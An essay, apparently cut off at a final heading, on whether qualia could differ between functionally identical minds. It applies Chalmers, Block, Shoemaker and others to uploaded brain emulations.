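# Whether phenomenal character could vary independently of a mind's functional organisation

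## What phenomenal character and functional organisation are

Phenomenal character is what it is like for a subject to have an experience, and functional organisation is the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind's organisation settles the character of its experiences. If it does not, two minds could process information in the same way and still differ in how red looks to them or how pain feels, or one of them could have no experience at all. In 1689 John Locke described a case of this general kind, in which violets look to one man as marigolds look to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* says he was apparently the first to set the idea out explicitly. In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor used the idea to argue against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a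 certain causal part in a system. The dispute also matters for emulations, which are computer models of particular brains detailed enough to reproduce a person's thought and behaviour, because an emulation might keep someone's memories and way of talking but lose part of what their experiences were like.

### Experience and its qualities

The sting of a pinch on the back of the hand is an example of phenomenal character. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, introduces consciousness through examples like this and contrasts them with mental processes that have no feel, such as the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina. There is no agreed definition of consciousness in terms of causes and effects, but he thinks shared examples are enough to pick out the topic. Starting without such a definition also suits the present question, because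 defining experience by its causes and effects would rule out in advance that it could vary while they stay the same.

Qualia (singular: quale) are the properties by which experiences resemble and differ from one another in what they are like. When someone looks at a vermilion patch, then a crimson one, then a turquoise one, the experience of crimson has a quale that the other two lack. It also has a broader quale, Q<sub>R</sub>, which it shares with experiences of the vermilion patch, blood and ripe tomatoes, but not with the experience of turquoise. The colour words here only identify the property. "Q<sub>R</sub>" does not mean "an experience of something looking red", just as "Eugene Cernan" does not mean "the last man to walk on the moon", even if someone first learns whom the name refers to from that description.

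Qualia in this modest sense are hard to object to. Frank Jackson and Daniel Dennett, philosophers on opposite sides of the older debate, used the word for something stronger. Jackson meant features of experience "which no amount of purely physical information includes". Dennett, who rejected qualia, meant properties that are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the apparent disagreement about whether qualia exist is about what the word means. Someone can accept that experiences have qualia in the modest sense and still think that every quale is physical, or that none could change without a change in function.

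### Functional organisation

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a functional organisation by three things:

1. how many components there are, described abstractly;
2. how many states each of them can be in;
3. rules by which every component's state follows from the inputs and from the states that all the components were in before, and by which the outputs follow from those earlier states.

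The definition leaves out what the components are. A very small device shows how this works. It has two components, A and B, each either on or off, along with one input and one output, and it runs in steps. Writing I for the input, O for the output and a prime for the next step, the rules are:

- A′ = I (A comes on if the input is on now, and otherwise goes off);
- B′ = A or B (B comes on if either component is on now);
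- O′ = B (the output comes on if B is on now).

A brief input turns on A. B comes on one step later, and the output comes on one step after that. B then stays on permanently, because B is one of the things that turn B on. A burglar alarm that rings until someone dismantles it could follow these rules.

An engineer could build the device from relays, which are switches that a current closes and a spring reopens, or from spring-loaded valves that water pressure opens.

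| In the organisation | In the relay device | In the water device |
|---|---|---|
| Input on | Current in the button's wire | Pressure in the inlet pipe |
| A on | Relay A closed | Valve A open |
| B on | Relay B closed | Valve B open |
| What turns B on | Current through relay A or relay B | Pressure through valve A or valve B |
| Output on | Current in the bell's wire | Water at the spout |

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, says that a physical thing has a given organisation if it can be divided into parts whose states can be matched to the formal states so that every rule describes a reliable causal connection. Two components and one input, each on or off, make eight combinations, so eight conditionals must hold for each device. For example, if the input is on while A and B are off, then at the next step A must be on and B still off. In the relay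 device, the current closes relay A, but B's coil receives no current because both switches that could feed it were open. In the water device, the pressure opens valve A, but valve B receives no pressure because both valves that could feed it were closed. The other seven conditionals also hold in both devices, since the connections run between the same parts.

These conditionals cover what would happen in other circumstances as well as what actually happens. A row of light bulbs that happened to flash in the right order would not have the organisation, because no flash causes the next. Chalmers uses this requirement against Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any physical object carries out almost any simple computation under some labelling of its states.

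Two systems are functional isomorphs at a given time if they share an organisation at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states. If a burglar has tripped the relay alarm but not the water alarm, the two are not isomorphs at that moment. Chalmers adds the condition about states because a sleeping twin might otherwise count as sharing a waking person's organisation, even though the twin does not share that person's experiences.

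### Grain

Suppose a third device is a ratchet wheel with three positions: resting, tripped and locked. An input moves it from resting to tripped. At the next step it moves to locked whatever the input, and from then on it drives the output. For any sequence of inputs, the wheel gives the same outputs as the relays. Whether it has the same function as the relays depends on how finely we describe them. The two match if we describe only their inputs and outputs, but not if we describe their interacting parts, because the wheel has one part where the relay device has two. If the description goes down to coils, springs and molecules, even the relays and the valves differ.

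Grain is how finely a description divides a system into parts and states. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) get a coarser grain by grouping a system's detailed states into classes and ignoring the differences within each class. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. The critical grain for consciousness would then be the coarsest one that keeps every difference that matters to experience. Computational functionalists, who hold that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, place it at the level of the algorithm, so any two systems running the same algorithm have the same experience. Biological naturalists place it lower, in the physical details of living tissue.

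Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. In the brain, he thinks, the level of neurons probably suffices, and a coarser one might. This requirement excludes very crude descriptions, such as one that treats the brain as two interacting hemispheres, but it does not select a single grain. The three positions of the ratchet wheel also determine everything the wheel will do, and a large enough table of positions could in principle do the same for a person's behaviour. Ma and Kanai (2026) similarly argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that many grains are compatible with the same abstract pattern of transitions, so the pattern alone cannot settle which grain matters. They would look for the answer in how the system responds to interventions on its parts. They also think that Chalmers requires the causal relations among internal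 states to match, not just the table of transitions. The clearest case, and the one Chalmers mostly discusses, is a neuron-by-neuron match.

How we define functional organisation affects what would count as a counterexample to the claim that it determines phenomenal character. An emulation might give the same answers as a person without reproducing how that person's neurons interact. If it felt nothing, that would show only that giving the same answers doesn't guarantee the same phenomenal character.

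Comparing mental states coarsely but brains finely can also make it look as though the same mental state already occurs in very different materials. Philosophers have often said that humans and octopuses both feel hunger although their brains are unlike. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, reply that this example mixes the two grains. At a fine grain the mental states differ too, because octopuses seek different food, in different ways and under different conditions. At a coarse grain, neuroscientists regularly identify the same brain areas in different species. This criticism of the octopus example seems fair, and it removes some of the supposed evidence that experience does not depend on material. But it gives no reason to think that a neuron-by-neuron copy in silicon would feel different.

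### Role and realizer

A role is a causal job within an organisation, and a realizer is the physical thing or process that does the job in a given system. Relay B and valve B are different realizers of the same role, which is to come on after A and stay on. The distinction depends on the level of detail, since the coil and the spring inside the relay have roles of their own.

The usual example in philosophy is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) offers a deliberately simple theory on which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire for the state to end. Suppose that in humans the firing of certain nerve fibres, C-fibres, plays this causal role. Role functionalists say that pain is the higher-level property of having some state that plays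 the role. Realizer functionalists say that pain, at least in humans, is the C-fibre firing itself, and that the role only helps us to identify it. A silicon system with the same functional organisation would therefore have pain on the role view, whereas on the realizer view it would have a state that plays the role of pain but might not be the state that humans have.

### Organisational invariance and the kinds of possibility

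Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. Most properties do not carry over to functional isomorphs. If a surgeon replaced the parts of a digestive system one at a time with pieces of metal, preserving the causal pattern throughout, the system would after a while stop breaking down food. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal organisation as one in the air without flying. But an alarm that stays on once tripped would still do so if its relays were replaced with valves. The dispute is about whether phenomenal character also carries over. Chalmers argues that it does, mainly by imagining a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips.

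An opponent who says that isomorphs *could* differ in experience may have any of three kinds of possibility in mind. A scenario is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. It is metaphysically possible if things could really have been that way, given the natures of the things involved. On the usual view, which some philosophers dispute, a scenario can be logically possible without being metaphysically possible. For example, the meaning of the word "gold" doesn't tell us that gold has atomic number 79, so there is no contradiction in gold with a different number, but nothing with a different number could have been gold. A scenario is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it, which is the most demanding of the three conditions. Chalmers remarks that we can make perfect sense of a world without relativity without falsifying Einstein's theory.

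Analytic functionalism is a claim about what mental words mean, so it would be refuted if an isomorph with different experiences were even logically possible. Refuting the claim that phenomenal properties *are* functional properties, as water is H<sub>2</sub>O, requires a metaphysically possible counterexample. Organisational invariance is a claim about the laws of our world, so only a nomologically possible counterexample would refute it. Chalmers can therefore grant that isomorphs without experience are intelligible and still deny that anyone could build one.

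The same test helps to sort the positions that recur in the debate.

| Position | What its defenders hold | An isomorph with different experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic functionalism | Words such as "pain" mean causal roles that common sense already recognises | Refutes the view if logically possible |
| Psychofunctionalism | Mental states are the causal roles that scientific psychology discovers | Refutes the view if metaphysically possible |
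| Nonreductive functionalism | Organisation fixes experience by natural law; whether experience is anything more than organisation stays open | Refutes the view only if nomologically possible |
| Mind–brain identity | Each type of experience is a type of neural state | Is to be expected if the isomorph has no such neural states |
| Biological naturalism | Consciousness depends on properties of living tissue and not on computation alone | Is to be expected if the isomorph lacks those properties |
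| Illusionism | Experiences seem to have phenomenal properties but do not really have them | Is impossible as described, since there is no such property to differ |

Chalmers holds nonreductive functionalism, which he considers compatible with some forms of both physicalism and dualism. Illusionists change the question more than the others do, by asking why people judge that they have phenomenal properties. If judging is functional, functional isomorphs will make the same judgements.

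### Absence, exchange and loss

Organisational invariance requires that experiences match in every respect, so it could fail in more than one way. One is absent qualia, where the isomorph has no experience at all. Block imagined the population of China, linked by satellite to an artificial body, passing messages to duplicate the organisation of his brain for a time. He found it absurd that this arrangement would feel anything beyond what its members felt. Chalmers answers that it seems just as absurd for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons to produce experience, and they do. His reply shows that a sense of absurdity is a poor guide to what the laws of nature allow, though it does not show that Block's nation would be conscious.

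In a case of inverted qualia, the isomorph's experiences differ systematically from the original's, for example with red and green exchanged. Some philosophers, such as Sydney Shoemaker, hold that this is a coherent possibility but that a functional duplicate with no consciousness is not. On this view, functional organisation could guarantee that a mind has experience without determining what the experience is like.

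An isomorph might also keep nearly all of its experience but lose one feature, such as the hurt of pain. It would still complain of a headache and reach for the aspirin, but the headache would not hurt. Losing the hurt of pain could reduce the number of different experiences a person has, whereas swapping their experiences of red and green would not. A pinch might feel just like a touch, though the person would still speak and act as if the pinch were worse.

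## The argument that an uploaded mind could lose a feature of experience

Four premises lead to the conclusion that an upload could go on talking about its headaches after they had stopped hurting:

1. An emulation reproduces the functional organisation of a person's brain down to some grain, but not what lies below it.
2. Organisation at that grain fixes the person's cognition and reports. Anything that shares it will think, remember and speak as the person does.
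3. One of the person's qualia depends partly on a physical property below that grain. Without the property, the quale would disappear or change even if the organisation stayed the same.
4. The computer that runs the emulation lacks the property.
5. Therefore the emulation can keep the person's cognition and reports while it lacks the quale or has a different one.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it, because a computer might happen to have the property in question, and then the emulation would lose nothing. A real upload is at risk only if premise 3 is also true under the actual laws of nature, not merely imaginable.

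### Who accepts the premises

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A model that produces the right outputs in some other way is a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A copy that leaves out nothing below the chosen level of detail is not an emulation either. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, remarks that loading a wiring diagram into hardware just like ours would amount to cloning the brain.

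People who hope to build emulations rely on premise 2. Anders Sandberg, who wrote an influential 2008 roadmap for the field with Nick Bostrom, assumes that emulators need to understand only the brain's parts and how they interact. Chalmers accepts the premise at the grain of neurons. Mandelbaum denies it at the grain of the connectome, the map of connections between neurons, which is the grain enthusiasts most often have in mind.

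Premise 3 divides people most. Özkural (2018) accepts it in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*. He holds that every mental state is a physical state. Since an emulation's physical states differ from a brain's, he expects its experience to have a different "texture" even though its logical structure is the same. Ned Block's biological theory, which Mandelbaum discusses sympathetically without endorsing, also supports the premise, because on that theory our particular neural hardware is essential to consciousness. Chalmers's organisational invariance contradicts premise 3 at the level of neurons. Özkural reports that the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec also expected a functional copy to have the same experience as the original.

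Mandelbaum counts two scientific theories as favourable to uploading. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when another mental state is about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Neither theory refers to neurons. But both are about what makes a state conscious at all, so their supporters could agree that an emulation is conscious and still wonder whether red looks the same to it as it does to us.

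Hardly anyone would dispute premise 4 if the property were being alive, but the premise is easier to dispute if the property is having an electric field, since computers have electric fields too.

### The grain of an emulation

By late 2026 the most complete brain models were of small animals. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord. Without training, the network steered a simulated body to 95% of the odour sources in its test arenas, compared with 18% for a network with shuffled connections. A year earlier, Zanichelli and colleagues had found only proofs of concept for mice and humans.

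A modeller has to decide which features of the brain to copy. These could include the wiring, the spikes (brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal), neuromodulators (chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond) and the electric fields that neural activity produces.

| What the modeller copies | What the program contains | What stays below the grain |
|---|---|---|
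| Wiring | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | The strength and delay of each synapse, and how each cell responds to input |
| Spikes | When each neuron fires, given its inputs | The chemistry that carries a signal across a synapse |
| Neuromodulators | How much of each chemical is present, and what it does to neurons | The molecules themselves |
| Electric fields | The strength of the field at each place and time | The field itself |

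A wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Writing about the fly-brain videos that spread online in September 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong or how slow each one is. When Minnick and colleagues ran the fly model with the wiring as they found it, an odour set off 68% of the Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. They brought the model close to that range by weakening one class of connection to about a seventh of its original strength. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng draws a similar lesson from the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have long had its complete wiring diagram but have not managed to emulate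 its brain activity.

Lifelike behaviour can also come from parts of a simulation other than the copied brain. A virtual fly that attracted a lot of attention in March 2026 can walk to food, groom itself and eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that separately trained controllers move its legs, and that the activity in its visual neurons has little influence on what it does. The model does not share a real fly's organisation, so it could not be used to test premise 3.

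Premises 2 and 3 must both be true at the same grain, and I think this is the hardest part of the argument to support. If an emulation copies only the brain's wiring, premise 3 is very plausible. Mandelbaum points out that drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring at all. But drugs also change what people do. A heavily sedated person speaks slowly and then stops speaking. So an emulation that ignored brain chemistry would get the person's behaviour wrong as well as their feelings, and premise 2 would be false.

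If the emulation also tracks every chemical that affects what neurons do, premise 2 becomes plausible, but the effects of drugs no longer support premise 3. When a drug raises someone's serotonin, there are more serotonin molecules between the neurons, and the neurons also start to influence one another differently. Özkural asks whether experience changes because the drug alters the computation or because the chemical reactions themselves are part of the experience. Giving people drugs cannot settle this, because the two changes happen together in a brain.

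Mandelbaum thinks the best response for functionalists may be to adopt what he calls "subneural functionalism", the view that the functional properties that matter lie below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. This would make uploading much harder, since scanners would need to capture far more detail. But it would not by itself give us any reason to believe that a sufficiently detailed emulation would lose a quale.

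### Three meanings of "computationally idle"

An emulation can think as the person does without the property in premise 3. Calling the property "computationally idle" for that reason could mean three different things. Suppose a synapse receives a signal *s* while a chemical is present in amount *p*, and its response is *r* = *f*(*s*, *p*).

- The chemical might have no physical effects. Changing *p* would then never change *r* or anything else in the physical world. A quale that was idle in this way would be epiphenomenal.
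- The chemical might have effects in brains that something else could produce. Changing *p* does change *r*, but a computer could store a number *n* equal to *p* and calculate *f*(*s*, *n*). It would get the same response without the chemical.
- The chemical might be a feature of the realizer that a computational description leaves out. The description would give *s*, *n* and *r*, but would not mention that in a brain a chemical does the job of *n*.

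The argument requires only that something else could produce the same effects as the property. Kidneys filter blood with tiny structures called nephrons, and these still do the filtering in kidneys even though a dialysis machine can filter blood without them. Likewise, a chemical could be part of what makes a burn hurt, and could help cause the scream, even though an emulation with a stored number in place of the chemical would scream at the same moment. People who reject the argument because they think it makes experience powerless are therefore objecting to something it does not assume.

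But a system may still need a property that its description omits. In flies, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fast escape take-off. It signals to a motor neuron partly through an electrical synapse, a direct connection between two cells that the connectome does not record. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the signal failed to get through. They then added an ordinary connection by hand to stand in for the electrical one. The motor neuron began to respond when this connection was as strong as 104 synapses on each side, and at 208 it fired once for every spike in the giant fibre. The missing electrical synapse mattered, but a different kind of connection could carry the signal instead.

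Someone might object that the comparison with dialysis is unfair, because engineers design a dialysis machine to do what a kidney does, whereas an emulator copies a brain part by part. If you copied a kidney that way and left out a type of cell that mattered, your copy would not filter blood, and if it did, you would start to doubt that the cells mattered. This is a good objection if the emulation leaves something out, but it is much weaker if the makers measured how each synapse responds and wrote a rule that gives the same responses. The rule includes the chemical's effect on those responses, even if the makers have never heard of the chemical. The emulation would then talk about pain as the person does, and this would not be a coincidence or the result of anyone programming it to imitate such talk. If a stored number could have the same effects as a quale, there is a further problem of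 how anyone could know of the quale, but that is separate from whether the quale has any effects.

### Simulating a property and having it

A weather program can model a storm without getting anything wet, but a computer that models a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 actually adds them. As with digestion and the burglar alarm, whether a simulation reproduces a property depends on whether the property is just a pattern of causes and effects. Functionalists think qualia are like addition in this respect, while defenders of premise 3 think at least some qualia are more like wetness.

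If the redness of red depended on the shape of the brain's electric field, an uploaded mind seems at least as likely to have a changed quale as a missing one. A program that models the field around a neuron stores the field's strengths as numbers. The charges that store those numbers have their own fields, but the layout of the chip determines their shape, so it would differ from the shape of the brain's field. Özkural expects a change for a more general reason. He takes seriously the view that every physical system has some experience, which would mean that an emulation has some experience whatever it runs on. He compares uploading to transferring a 35mm film to a digital format, where the pictures stay the same and the medium changes.

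The film comparison illustrates what it would mean for the medium to affect experience, but gives us no reason to think that it does. We can see the difference between film and digital video because we can watch both and our eyes respond differently to them, but nobody can observe a brain's experience and an emulation's side by side.

Another response is that simulated rain does wet simulated people. Özkural allows something like this for a quantum computer powerful enough to model any finite physical system perfectly. The wetness would be real for observers inside the simulation but only simulated for those outside it. An emulated person is inside the simulation, so perhaps simulated serotonin is all they need. But this assumes that what happens within the program determines what the emulated person experiences, and anyone who accepts premise 3 will deny that.

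So far the upload has been software made from a scan. A surgeon might instead replace a person's neurons with electronic parts that have the same inputs and outputs, but Premise 4 is harder to defend for that brain than for the software. Each electronic part sits where a neuron used to be and passes real currents to its neighbours, and the body's hormones still circulate around it. In the software, one processor may work through thousands of neurons in turn, and a signal along a nerve fibre becomes a number that the processor writes to memory and reads back later. Someone could reasonably think that the electronic brain still feels pain but the software does not.

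Özkural points out that even an electronic brain that reproduced all of the original's electrical signals very accurately could miss part of the experience, if chemical events are part of it. A convincing argument that the electronic brain keeps its qualia would still need a further step to cover the software. Under Chalmers's test for having an organisation, we would have to find parts of the computer, such as memory locations, whose states depend on one another as the neurons' states did.

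Scanning also raises the question of survival, because the original person may still be alive when the copy starts running. Mandelbaum treats this question separately from whether the copy would have the person's psychological features. We can do the same in the argument about qualia, asking whether two minds have the same kind of pain without deciding whether they are the same person.

### Losing one feature

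If all experience requires living tissue, an emulation on a computer has no experience at all, so there is no separate question about whether it still experiences colour. Losing only the redness of red would require a rather special brain, in which redness depends on a property that the emulation lacks and the person's other qualia depend only on properties that the brain and the emulation share. Something in the emulation would also have to play the missing property's functional role, or the person could no longer tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour.

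If organisation is enough for the taste of coffee, it is unclear why it would not be enough for red. One possible reason is that a particular type of cell or receptor occurs only in the pathway for red and contributes directly to the character of that experience. General arguments about silicon and flesh, if they succeed at all, apply to every quale, so they give no reason to single out red. Özkural's change of texture likewise affects the whole of experience. Neuromodulators are not promising candidates either, because they act so widely. Mandelbaum notes that in *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, they affect every neuron and every synapse. If serotonin molecules themselves mattered to experience, replacing them with numbers would probably alter many qualia together.

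Özkural also considers the hypothesis that experience depends on the exact pattern of a person's spikes. He cites research showing that these patterns differ between individuals. If the hypothesis is right, two people looking at the same sky may see different blues, but an emulation detailed enough to copy one person's spike patterns exactly would preserve that person's experience of blue.

People can easily mistake an exchange of colour qualia for a loss. If tomatoes came to look grey to an upload, it would have exchanged one colour quale for another. In a strict loss, a tomato would have no colour appearance at all, not even grey, although the upload still called it red and could pick it out from a pile of limes. In Mandelbaum's example of an exchange, the upload sees periwinkle where the person sees deep purple. He worries more about emotions and moods, because being calm or energetic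 is often central to how people think of themselves.

Pain is harder to separate from thought than colour is. Mandelbaum doubts that anyone could want anything, or be motivated to act, without feeling a certain way. Many theories say that a creature without desires could not have beliefs, so he suggests that an upload without feelings might not have beliefs. If the hurting is part of wanting a pain to stop, then removing the hurt also removes part of the wanting. The upload's cognition would have changed, contrary to premise 2.

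Mandelbaum adds that uploads without motivation would do nothing on their own. That may be true of an emulation that copies only the wiring, but it does not follow for a functional isomorph. Some state in the isomorph would still make it drop a hot pan and be more careful the next time. Whether that state is a desire depends partly on how we use the word. Defenders of the argument can avoid the question by using "cognition" only for the causal side of the mind, meaning what the upload infers, remembers, says and does. The upload could then lose the hurt while its cognition stayed the same, but "it thinks exactly as before" would mean less than most people would assume.

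## Whether an experience that does no work could be known or reported

If a stored number can make an upload complain of a headache just as felt pain can, it is hard to see how the complaint could be evidence of felt pain, even for whoever makes it. Some philosophers conclude that a functional duplicate of a conscious mind could not lack experience, and others that qualia do not exist.

### The population of China

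Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, first imagines a body that looks human but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lamps inside the head, and buttons there move the muscles. A crowd of little men works the buttons by following a table that describes a particular person. For each state the person could be in and each input, the table gives an output and the next state. A card on the wall shows the current state, and each man handles one entry in the table. For example, if the card reads G and lamp 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. In the version with the population of China, a billion people with radios replace the little men, and satellites display the letters. Chalmers reports that John Searle similarly argued that water pipes or wind machines with the right organisation would not be conscious.

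The organisation in Block's example is coarse. The whole system is in one state at a time, like the ratchet wheel, whereas a brain has billions of parts that change together. If the population felt nothing while working from a table, it would not follow that a neuron-by-neuron copy would feel nothing. The two systems also need different numbers of people. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that Block's example would take at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people, too many for anyone to imagine. With one person for each neuron, the system would need about 10<sup>11</sup>, roughly a dozen times the population of the world.

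Block anticipated Chalmers's reply that a mass of neurons is just as surprising a source of experience. He argues that we know we have both brains and qualia, so we have overwhelming reason to ignore doubts about brains, but no such reason to ignore doubts about the population. He adds that the population's builders designed it to mimic someone, and that this explains its screams better than pain does. His point about brains is fair, but it only leaves open whether the population has experiences. His point about mimicry is weaker. The design explains why a system with this organisation exists, but once the system is running, its inner states cause its screams, as ours do.

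Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, says that intuitions about hollow-headed systems are easy to manipulate, and that such a system seems to lack thoughts just as much as feelings. It is therefore a poor model for an upload that is supposed to think as before and lose only a quale.

### Shoemaker's argument against absent qualia

Sydney Shoemaker thought he could show that absent qualia are logically impossible. Block sets out the argument roughly as follows:

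1. If a state could do everything pain does without feeling like anything, then the feel of pain makes no difference to what pain causes.
2. If a feature of a mental state makes no difference to what the state causes, nobody can know about that feature.
3. We do know what our pains feel like.
4. Therefore no state could do everything pain does without feeling like anything.

Pain causes, among other things, the belief that one is in pain. A state with the same functional role but no feel would cause that belief too, so the feel seems to contribute nothing to the belief. Block compares qualia, on this picture, to the colour of the wires in a computer that nobody can open. The computer works the same whether the wires are red or green, so nobody could find out which colour they are.

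Block accepts that we know what our pains feel like, and he does not dispute that knowledge requires a causal connection. He denies that the feel of real pain would be useless just because a substitute, which he calls "ersatz pain", could replace it. An electrical computer could have the same functional organisation as one that works by moving fluid, but the fluid would still be essential to the computer that used it. Similarly, a mousetrap can work without a spring, but the spring in a spring trap still matters. The argument about uploads likewise requires only that something else could do what a quale does.

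Block also finds the phrase "makes no difference" ambiguous. It could mean that a particular pain could lose its feel and still have all the same effects, which the possibility of a feelingless isomorph does not show. It could also mean that some other state, without the feel, could have the same effects. The possibility of the isomorph would show this, but it does not follow that we cannot know about the feel. Block says that Shoemaker would beg the question if he assumed that it followed.

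Block's answer succeeds against the argument in its original form, although Shoemaker, in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, wrote a reply defending his conclusion.

 

Block's answer still leaves a difficulty. Suppose the fluid computer prints "I contain fluid". The statement is true, and the fluid helps to cause the printing. But the electrical copy prints the same words falsely. Adding a fluid sensor would not help, because an exact functional copy would replace the sensor with a part that sends the same signal without any fluid. The owners would have to open the case to find out which computer they had, whereas we normally think we know what our pains feel like without inspecting our brains.

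Shoemaker does allow inverted qualia. According to Block, Shoemaker holds that functional organisation does not fix the exact quality of a particular headache, but that we can still define pain, or something's looking red, by its functional role. Two people could then both be in pain but feel different qualities. The argument about knowledge does not rule this out, because each of them has a quality that can cause beliefs about it. Block objects that this way of saving functionalism works only if absent qualia are impossible, because otherwise a state could play the role of pain without having any quality.

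Losing one feature is a less obvious case. If a pinch came to feel just like a touch, the upload would still have some quality in each role. But it would believe that the two felt different, with no difference in feel to cause that belief. If Shoemaker's argument worked, it would seem to rule out this loss too.

### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

Chalmers faces a harder version of the problem because he thinks zombies are logically possible. A zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person but has no experience. Block's comparison with the two computers does not help, because a zombie has the same physical parts as the person. When the person says "I see vivid red", events in the brain explain the movements of the mouth, and the same explanation applies to the zombie. Experience therefore seems irrelevant to explaining what people say about experience, including what philosophers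 write about it. This is the paradox of phenomenal judgement, where "judgement" means little more than a disposition to report.

In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers admits that his original response to the paradox was one of the weaker parts of his book. He now puts more weight on the idea that experiences partly make up our beliefs about them. When someone attends to the red of a tomato and thinks "it's like this", the experience is part of the belief. A zombie's corresponding state lacks that part, though it leads to the same words. On this account, the person can know about the experience even if it did not cause the belief.

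The first of Shoemaker's two objections concerns what a zombie's judgements are about. They are causally connected to its brain states, and Shoemaker thinks this is enough for them to refer to those states and express knowledge of them. Everything that goes on in the zombie also goes on in us, so our own judgements would also be about brain states. Chalmers replies that a causal connection is not enough when the concept is a concept of experience. We can coherently suppose that experience has no effects, but not that atoms or dogs have none.

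Shoemaker also points out that the zombie reasons as well as we do, so it seems odd to call its judgement unjustified. Chalmers answers that the zombie lacks evidence that we have, and is not to blame for failing to notice this. That evidence gives a conscious person a reason for their belief, but it does not explain why their spoken report is true. Chalmers accepts that the paradox still applies to reports.

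### Whether our reports are true by luck

Suppose an isomorph says "I see vivid red" for the same computational reasons as we do, but has no such experience. The same kind of process then produces a false report in its case and a true one in ours, so it looks like luck that ours is true. Chalmers raised this worry in 2018, and Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, quotes his remark that consciousness can seem "something of a fortunate and optional extra". How much luck is involved depends on what a quale is.

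The problem is worst for epiphenomenalists, who think that brain events cause experiences but that experiences have no physical effects. The laws connecting brain events to experiences could have been different without changing anything physical. Pautz imagines laws that give everyone the same sensation all the time, like that of lying in a lukewarm pool. People would still praise sunsets and complain of toothache. Chalmers (2002), in *Philosophy of mind*, says that under epiphenomenalism the match between reports and experiences seems "something of a lucky coincidence".

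An epiphenomenalist could answer that the experience and the report go together because the same brain state causes both. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, respond with two machines that make sounds and print words. The first makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH" and a soft buzz before it prints "LOUD", which a common cause inside the machine could explain. The second makes a high-pitched sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". A common cause could explain why each word follows a particular sound, but we would still want to know why the words describe the sounds.

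Pautz thinks there is no deep problem about luck if a quale is identical to its realizer. Suppose that seeing vivid red is a carbon-based brain state, and that a silicon isomorph has a different state that plays the same role. On this theory the isomorph does not have our experience, but its reports are reliably true of its own state. In the same way, people on a planet whose rivers contained a different liquid could speak truly when they called that liquid "water". Pautz suggests that identity theorists should treat the difference between the two states as trivial, with neither more valuable than the other, which would make it unremarkable that we have the carbon one.

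But if the difference is trivial, an upload loses nothing that matters. Someone who fears that an upload would feel nothing, and that this would be terrible, cannot accept this answer. They could still say that in human brains the quale reliably causes the report. A convincing robot dog could make us say "there's a dog", but we aren't right by luck when we say it about a real dog. The comparison helps only up to a point, because we could discover our mistake by examining the robot more closely, while no test the isomorph gave itself would reveal its own.

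Nonreductive functionalists have a different advantage. If organisation fixes experience by natural law, every isomorph of a person who sees vivid red also sees vivid red, so all their reports of seeing it are true. However, organisational invariance requires only that isomorphs have the same experiences as one another, so a law that gave all of them the lukewarm sensation would satisfy it. Something else must explain why the actual laws make the reports true. Pautz argues that making the laws metaphysically necessary would not help, because the match between experience and behaviour would be just as striking and unexplained.

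Illusionists avoid the coincidence because they hold that neither the person nor the isomorph has phenomenal properties, so there are none to vary. But accepting illusionism means giving up Shoemaker's premise that we know what our pains feel like, at least if the feel is a phenomenal property. Many people will be more confident of that premise than of anything in the argument about luck. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main positions can explain why people report what they do about consciousness, and that we cannot tell which explanation is correct. If so, we could not tell whether illusionists are right even from a complete account of the brain processes behind the report "I see vivid red".

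### Zombies and organisational invariance

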